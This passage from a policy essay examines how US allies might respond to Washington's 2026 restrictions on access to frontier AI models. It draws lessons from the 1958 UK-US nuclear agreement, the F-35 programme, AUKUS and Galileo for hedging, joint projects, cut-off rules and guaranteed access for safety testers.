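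Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. They cite officials' approval of customer lists and the new pre-release reviews as signs of a pattern. In September, the White House asked companies to hold models back from British testers. This supports their argument, since it was a second case within four months of Washington restricting an ally's access without published rules. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider shift "towards ad hoc government control". Washington reduced the damage by lifting the order quickly, but that did not make its next decision easier to predict.

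The earlier cases suggest that six months is too short a time to judge.

| Case | Start | Alternative in use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| European reactor fuel | US stops new orders, 1974 | Eurodif plant, 1979 | 5 |
| British bomb | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | First test, 1952 | 6 |
| Satellites sold as free of US parts | New export rules, 1999 | Chinasat 6B, 2007 | 8 |
| Galileo | Commission proposal, 1999 | First services, 2016 | 17 |

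Switching can be much faster in AI because downloading a model takes hours, but building a competitor to Anthropic would still be slow. If Europe had decided in June 2026 to build one, the only visible signs by December would be speeches, budgets and pledges like the one in Paris.

But allies often talk about leaving without doing it. After the Snowden leaks, Chancellor Angela Merkel called for a European internet, and Kerry recalls a search for alternatives to American technology. Distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Yet European companies' share of their own cloud market roughly halved between 2017 and 2022, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google grew. Despite their distrust, customers bought more American services because these were better or cheaper than European ones.

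### Hedging is cheaper than leaving

A rough calculation shows why a government that fears a cut-off is more likely to prepare a fallback model than to abandon common standards. Suppose the fallback costs $30 million a year to keep ready, and a cut-off would cost the country $300 million without it and $100 million with it. The fallback is then worth having if the chance of a cut-off in a given year is more than 15 percent, since $30 million is 15 percent of the $200 million it would save.

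Now suppose the government could avoid the whole $300 million loss by running its own frontier programme for $1 billion a year. To justify the cost on these grounds, it would have to expect more than three cut-offs a year. Many governments may well have raised their estimates above 15 percent because of the June order, but it is very unlikely that any now expect three cut-offs a year.

The calculation leaves out governments' other reasons to build, such as industrial policy and military independence. It also assumes that the fallback is good enough to cut the loss by two-thirds, which would be optimistic for a cyber-defence team. For most other users, the sensible response to an unreliable supplier is to keep buying from it and prepare for the next interruption. This does little to weaken the common standard, because they continue to use models that have gone through American and sometimes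 British testing.

The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to buy home-grown systems for national security data and American technology for business. That would weaken common standards in national security work, where few people outside an intelligence agency would know which model it used or how anyone had tested it.

### Which standards cover the alternatives

Allies could stop using American models entirely without lowering their standards. The EU's rules still cover a French company that switches from Claude to Mistral, at least if it uses Mistral's largest models. The company loses the American review before release, but that review is voluntary and unpublished. Mistral's models are also less capable and therefore less dangerous.

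Chinese models have also passed a review. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that by the end of 2025, developers had registered more than 700 with China's internet regulator, each after a security assessment. But allies did not help write those tests, which partly cover political content, and Z.ai was still able to release GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. If a hospital runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines, no developer is watching for misuse. The third step of the critics' argument is therefore fairly strong for Chinese open-weight models but weak for Mistral.

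Open weights do have one advantage for common standards: nobody can keep allied testers away from them, the way Anthropic kept AISI away from Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. If allies use more open-weight models, their testers will know more about the models people are running but have less power to make anyone fix them.

The September episode also shows that a joint standard can weaken without any ally leaving it. Britain was still buying American models when it lost early access to one, much as it had lost its veto over the use of the atomic bomb in 1948.

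### Whether AI could have its own Galileo

Supporters of a European frontier model can point to 2004 and argue that Washington would negotiate properly with an ally that had its own model. If criminals could use a French model to break into American hospitals, the US government would want a say in how its developer tested it. France could then ask for something in return, such as notice before a cut-off or guaranteed access for its testers.

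The cost is a serious obstacle. The EU spent a little over €10 billion on Galileo over about two decades, and Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A navigation satellite also stays useful for ten years or more, whereas a frontier model can fall behind in three months. In 2004, Europe could bargain with only a plan because everyone believed it could build the satellites if it kept paying. A plan to match Anthropic would be much less believable.

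The incentives also differ. Each side gained from keeping to the navigation agreement because compatible signals made both systems more useful. A shared testing requirement delays both sides' models, so each would gain by quietly doing less than it promised. Anyone with a suitable antenna can check whether a satellite sends the agreed signal, but an outsider can't check how a company tested a closed model without access to the model and the company's records.

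## Sharing between partners who build and govern together

An ally that cannot afford its own frontier AI programme might still avoid one-sided dependence by joining a shared programme. In a partnership, each country contributes something the other needs, and the countries promise access in a treaty or contract and set standards together. By contrast, Qatar buys American chips on terms that Washington largely decides. If Qatar were a partner, Washington would also lose something by cutting it off.

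The United States has worked with close allies in roughly this way on nuclear weapons, fighter aircraft and submarines. The partners in each programme are unequal, so the programmes are a fair test of how much protection a junior partner gets in practice.

### The nuclear agreement of 1958

The 1946 Act shut Britain out of American nuclear work, and Britain got back in by building its own weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched a month before the second test, had made Washington keener to pool research with allies. In July 1958 a new American law allowed the US government to share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" alone. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

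The original *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) covers secret information about weapons and the sale of one submarine reactor with ten years' fuel. It rules out handing over finished weapons. Neither country may pass the other's secrets to a third without permission, or let its security rules fall below those in force when the agreement began. The agreement sets no similar minimum for safety. The receiving country is responsible for how it uses a design, and the sending country does not promise that the design is accurate.

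Either side could end the exchange of information only at the end of the first ten years or of a later five-year term, and had to give a year's notice. Britain therefore always had at least a year's warning, and almost six years' if the deadline for giving notice had just passed. By comparison, Anthropic had about 90 minutes' warning in June 2026. But the notice period protected only the agreement as a whole. Each government decides for itself whether sharing something would be an unreasonable risk to its security, so Washington could keep the agreement and still refuse to hand over the next design.

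Most of the exchange happens in joint working groups of scientists and officials. In Hansard's *Mutual Defence Agreement*, part of the official record of Parliament, a British minister called these groups the "focal points" for technical exchanges. They cover subjects from warhead physics to counter-terrorism, and group 41 dealt with responding to warhead accidents. Hansard's *Joint Working Groups* records 226 meetings connected with the groups in 1998, more than four a week, with about two-thirds held in the United States. With that much routine contact, a dispute over one subject need not stop work on the others.

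Britain remained partly dependent on the United States under the nuclear partnership. Nonproarchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) describes a 1987 memo to the defence secretary that raised concerns about growing reliance on the United States for some parts of the programme that did not affect the use of the weapons. The Ministry of Defence sees the arrangement as worthwhile, and says in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* that cooperation has cut costs significantly while Britain keeps operational control.

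The two governments have amended the agreement ten times since 1958, according to the US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The latest amendment removed the deadline for American transfers of enriched uranium, as IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) shows by comparing the old and new wording. That gives Britain a more secure supply. Twenty-seven MPs signed a motion, UK Parliament's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), objecting that Parliament also loses a regular chance to review the arrangement.

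### Two reviews of warhead safety

In 1990 the US House Armed Services Committee asked a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell to examine the safety of American nuclear weapons. The panel's report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), compared the weapons with limits that officials had set in 1968. For example, the chance that a warhead would go off too early was to be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire.

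The panel found that the government had known about serious problems for at least ten years without addressing them. It was especially worried about the new Trident II missile. The missile's W88 warheads contained an explosive that a violent accident could set off, and they sat close to a rocket motor whose fuel could also explode. Even without a nuclear explosion, such an accident could scatter plutonium. A safer explosive existed, but it held only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so using it would have made the warheads heavier. The panel wanted independent "red teams" to challenge every design and take any unresolved disagreements with the designers directly to the defence and energy secretaries.

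Britain was about to put Trident II missiles with British warheads on its submarines. The American report did not bind Britain, but the government still asked the defence ministry's chief scientist, Ronald Oxburgh, to review British weapons in light of Drell's findings, according to Hansard (1992).

Oxburgh's group saw no need for significant redesign of weapons in service or on order, including Trident. But it thought safety arrangements were weaker for the system as a whole than for individual weapons, Bellamy (1992) reported in *'Champion' urged for nuclear safety*. The government published the review with a few cuts for secrecy and accepted all 20 published recommendations, plus three secret ones. The recommendations included a formal design review of each weapon every seven years and a "champion" to audit the ministry's safety work. Hansard (1994) records that the ministry set up a nuclear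 weapon safety group in January 1993, as the review had recommended.

Britain was free to judge its partner's warnings for itself. By 1996 the ministry had carried out 18 of the 20 recommendations made by Britain's own reviewers, according to Hansard (1996). It postponed one about future weapons. It also decided against requiring warhead designers to attend every inspection, because it could address the underlying concern in another way.

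Safety ideas may also have passed from Britain to the United States. The British defence secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, told Parliament that Drell had recommended copying Britain's permanent, independent committee on weapon safety. The panel did propose a similar committee, though its summary does not mention Britain.

### The F-35

The F-35 is an American-led fighter aircraft that eight allies originally helped pay for. Belfield explains that their contributions determined how much technology they received, which contracts their companies could bid for and how soon they got aircraft. Britain was the only partner at the top level. It joined the early work in 1995 and promised $2 billion in 2001, about a tenth of the planned development cost. British companies make about 15 percent of each aircraft by value, including the rear fuselage and the fan that lets one version land vertically.

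Britain was a partner in the F-35 programme but did not get the source code, which engineers need to change the aircraft's software. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told American senators that Britain would not buy the F-35 unless it could operate and upgrade the jet independently. President Bush and Tony Blair announced in May that Britain would have "operational sovereignty", and Britain signed up to the next phase that December. But in 2009 an American programme official said that no partner would receive the code.

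Britain got a narrower arrangement. It and Australia use a laboratory at an American air base in Florida to prepare mission data, the files an F-35 uses to recognise threats such as enemy radars. British staff can update these files, but they depend on the American-led programme for deeper changes.

Turkey's contribution to the F-35 programme made its removal slower and more expensive for the United States, but did not prevent it. Turkey joined in 2002, put in $175 million, planned to buy 100 aircraft and made more than 900 parts. In July 2019 it took delivery of a Russian S-400 air-defence system. The United States feared that the system's radar could help Russia learn to detect the F-35, and within a week of the delivery it announced Turkey's removal. It also kept the aircraft it had already built for Turkey. The Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million replacing Turkish suppliers,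 some of which were still delivering parts in 2022.

The partners handle safety better than they handle control. After an American F-35 crashed in South Carolina in September 2018, the joint programme office announced a pause in flying so that crews could inspect an engine fuel tube. Britain paused some flights but continued trials on its new aircraft carrier. When a Japanese F-35 crashed in April 2019, Japan grounded its other F-35s, but the United States kept flying its own. The programme shares safety warnings, and each government decides whether its own pilots should fly.

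For AI, this would mean that all partners heard about a dangerous fault at the same time, and each could decide for itself whether to stop using the model. That would improve on June 2026, when Washington decided for everyone. This arrangement works less well if the fault endangers people outside the country that keeps the model running. A faulty F-35 mostly endangers its pilot and the people below, but someone could use a faulty model in one country to attack a hospital in another.

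### AUKUS

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines that carry conventional weapons. The United States had shared its submarine reactors with only one other country, Britain, in 1958. Australia is to buy at least three American submarines from the early 2030s and later build a new class with Britain. It is also paying about $3 billion towards American shipyards and preparing a naval base for American and British submarines.

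Australia has no nuclear power stations, so it could not bring reactor experience. It has to become "sovereign ready", the partners' term for being able to own, operate, maintain and regulate the submarines safely. Its sailors train in the American and British navies. A 2024 Australian law requires everyone involved to keep the reactors safe as far as reasonably practicable, and created a separate regulator to check that they do. Australia must also dispose of the used fuel. Under American law, the president has to certify that Australia can host and operate the submarines before transferring any.

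This is much closer to a joint safety standard than anything in the published chip deals. Australia had to accept a demanding safety duty and write it into its own law to receive a dangerous technology. But it had no realistic way to refuse, because no other supplier offered comparable terms.

The liability terms show the difference in status. Under the 1958 agreement, Britain had to cover the United States for any harm from the reactor it bought. In July 2024, the two governments agreed to replace that duty with a mutual waiver of claims. Eleven days later, Australia signed an agreement promising to cover both of them for nuclear risks. Any of the three can leave that agreement with a year's notice. In 2025, the Pentagon spent about six months reviewing whether AUKUS still suited American interests.

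The partnership also makes it easier to trade in weapons and military technology. Since September 2024, approved companies in the three countries have been able to exchange many such items without an American export licence. The exemption has many exclusions, including long-range missile technology and naval nuclear propulsion, which comes under the separate submarine agreement. The United States had already signed treaties with Britain and Australia for the same purpose in 2007, but companies made little use of them.

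To get the exemption, both allies had to show that their export controls were comparable to American ones. The State Department declined to certify this in April 2024 but certified it in August. In March, Australia had passed a law making it a crime to give certain military technology to some foreigners inside Australia without a permit, much like the American deemed-export rule. The condition concerned security, but the same method would also suit safety. The United States could exempt an ally from licences for AI chips and models once the ally's law required comparable safety testing, provided that American law required such testing too.

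| Junior partner | What it brought | How long trust took | Could it refuse a standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1958 agreement | Its own working bombs | 12 years from the 1946 Act | Yes for its own warheads, no for protecting shared secrets |
| Britain, F-35 | $2 billion, advanced parts | 11 years from joining to the promise of operational sovereignty | It could decide when to fly, but could not get the source code |
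| Turkey, F-35 | $175 million, over 900 parts | Removed after 17 years | No, it lost its place over a security condition |
| Australia, AUKUS | Money, a base, new laws | 3 years to the submarine agreement | No |

Britain had the most freedom where it already had a working alternative. Junior partners that contributed money and components had a better position than customers, but none of these programmes gave them a vote on what the United States would share.

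### A joint project led by the United States

Belfield proposes using the F-35 programme as a template for frontier AI. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would pay in advance for the next generation of chips and put them in one very large American data centre, which American security agencies would guard. They would train a frontier model there and test it before, during and after training. Partner countries could then use it online, or a licensed organisation in each country could receive the weights under monitoring. If the first model went well, the partners would build a bigger data centre for the next one.

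Allies in a joint project would contribute money, researchers, electricity and their place in the chip supply chain. In return, they would know when a large training run was about to start and could object. Belfield argues that a government that has to explain its plans to partners is less likely to make a reckless decision in secret. He ranks a joint project above a purely private or purely American one on safety and legitimacy, below the American one on security, and last on feasibility.

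Allies would probably not get a vote. Belfield expects the United States to notify or consult them and then decide, and he relies on their freedom to withdraw to restrain it. The F-35 programme is not an encouraging precedent, since Britain threatened to leave in 2006 and got only part of what it wanted. An ally that had spent billions on a data centre in Texas would also find it hard to leave, because it could not take the chips home.

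The biggest obstacle is that companies already own the models and do not need governments' money. About $670 billion is going into American firms' computing clusters this year. Belfield expects a frontier training run by 2030 to need about five gigawatts of power. At the current cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centre would cost $190 billion. If Britain paid a tenth, as it did for F-35 development, its share would be $19 billion. It has so far committed £2 billion to public AI computing.

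Belfield would get companies to join the project by having chipmakers sell their best chips to it first, and perhaps eventually only to it. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to join or fall behind. They would surely fight this, and the plan may put less pressure on Google, which designs many of its own chips. The plan would also replace several competing developers with one, which would reduce racing but expose every partner to a single project's mistakes.

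### A project without the United States

Belfield suggests that if Washington refused to include its allies, they could threaten to build a frontier model together. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan makes the chips, South Korea and Japan supply other essential parts, Britain and Canada have strong researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plentiful electricity. The allies could also slow an American project by withholding some of these resources. He cites a proposal for the EU to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could form the core of the allies' project.

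That would be €14 billion to €20 billion a year. Even the higher figure is about half of what Anthropic alone now spends on computing. The partners would also have to split the money among several countries that each wanted a data centre.

Defence is a harder problem than funding. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American protection, and Belfield doubts that they could replace it or that Britain and France would extend their own nuclear protection to Asia. Washington could tell Taiwan to choose between the project and American weapons. The project would also need Nvidia's chips, or others that fall under American export rules, so the allies would have to ask for American permission before they could start a project meant to escape American control.

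Private ownership matters here too. The allied companies with the most to contribute, such as ASML and TSMC, earn much of their money from American customers and would not want to cut them off. Mistral could lead the work on models, but Japan and Canada might be reluctant to pay for a French company's growth.

Woodward and Rogoyski favour a more modest kind of pooling, in which neighbouring countries share data centres for running models and agree on how to govern them. Small countries can manage this, and it gives them a better fallback. It does not give them a frontier model, so it would do little to make Washington negotiate.

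### Rules for cutting off access

Allies might gain more from a promise about access to the American models they already use. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate assurances like those countries seek for energy and military supplies. Under their proposal, Washington would publish the grounds on which it may restrict a model, consult allies first, exempt some allied users and offer a remedy if it broke the rules. National cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and the teams that respond to attacks would keep their access even during a general shutdown.

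Even short notice would help. The cyber-defence team in the earlier example loses its model for 18 days and needs 14 days to set up a fallback. Without notice, it misses 142 flaws. With a week's notice, it could finish half the setup before the cut-off and would miss 107, and with an exemption it would miss none.

But an official who learns that criminals can turn a model into a weapon will not want to wait a week to suspend it. A sensible rule would therefore let Washington order an immediate suspension for a few days, after which it would have to show allied officials its evidence or lift the order. Exempting defenders also carries a risk, because they are the users most likely to have a version with fewer safeguards, which makes their accounts the most attractive to thieves. That is a good reason to limit the exemption to a short list of well-protected organisations, though a small hospital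 might then not qualify.

A promise from the US government would not bind Anthropic. The company could still retire a model, raise its price or stop serving a country where it was losing money. An ally would need a contract with the company as well as the government's promise, and the contract would have to cover future models, because guaranteed access to Fable 5 will not be worth much in two years.

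An ally also could not easily enforce the government's side. Under the 2024 amendment to the nuclear agreement, Britain and the United States settle disagreements by consulting each other, with no outside body to decide. If Washington would not accept an outside body in its closest nuclear partnership, it is unlikely to accept one for frontier AI. An ally can realistically hope for, at most, an American law that sets out the criteria, which officials would find harder to ignore than a diplomatic letter.

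### A guaranteed place for testers

The joint working groups of 1958 are a good model for testing AI. Under a similar agreement, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI would receive each new frontier model at the same time, with its safeguards off, and would have a minimum number of days to examine it. Permanent groups on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would meet regardless of how well the two countries' leaders were getting on. Britain's access now depends on permission, which the White House withdrew and restored within weeks in the autumn of 2026.

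In 2026 Britain can contribute testers who find flaws that the Americans miss, much as it could contribute its own bombs in 1958. But a treaty modelled on the 1958 agreement might not have prevented the autumn hold, because that agreement lets each government judge which secrets are too risky to share. Such a treaty would still have required Washington to consult London before deciding what to share, and given Britain a formal basis for asking the reasons for the decision.

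The most serious difficulty for this proposal is ownership. In 1958 the two governments owned the weapons they were discussing. The US government does not own Claude or GPT-6, so it can promise not to stop companies from sharing them, but it cannot promise that the companies will do so. To guarantee access, Congress would have to make American companies hand their unreleased products to a foreign agency. The companies could reasonably object that a leak would help their rivals, and AISI's accident in July would weaken Britain's case.

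Britain could make testing a condition of sale, as the EU partly does, instead of relying on Congress. This would not work for models that companies offer only to American organisations. For those, Washington could make allied testing a condition of something the companies want, such as help with exports.

Allies could get some of the benefit without access to the models. Britain's warhead review began with an American report that the US Government Printing Office sold to the public. If CAISI published the tests it ran on each model and the kinds of failure it found, leaving out details that would help an attacker, British and Japanese testers could look for the same faults in the models they can examine.
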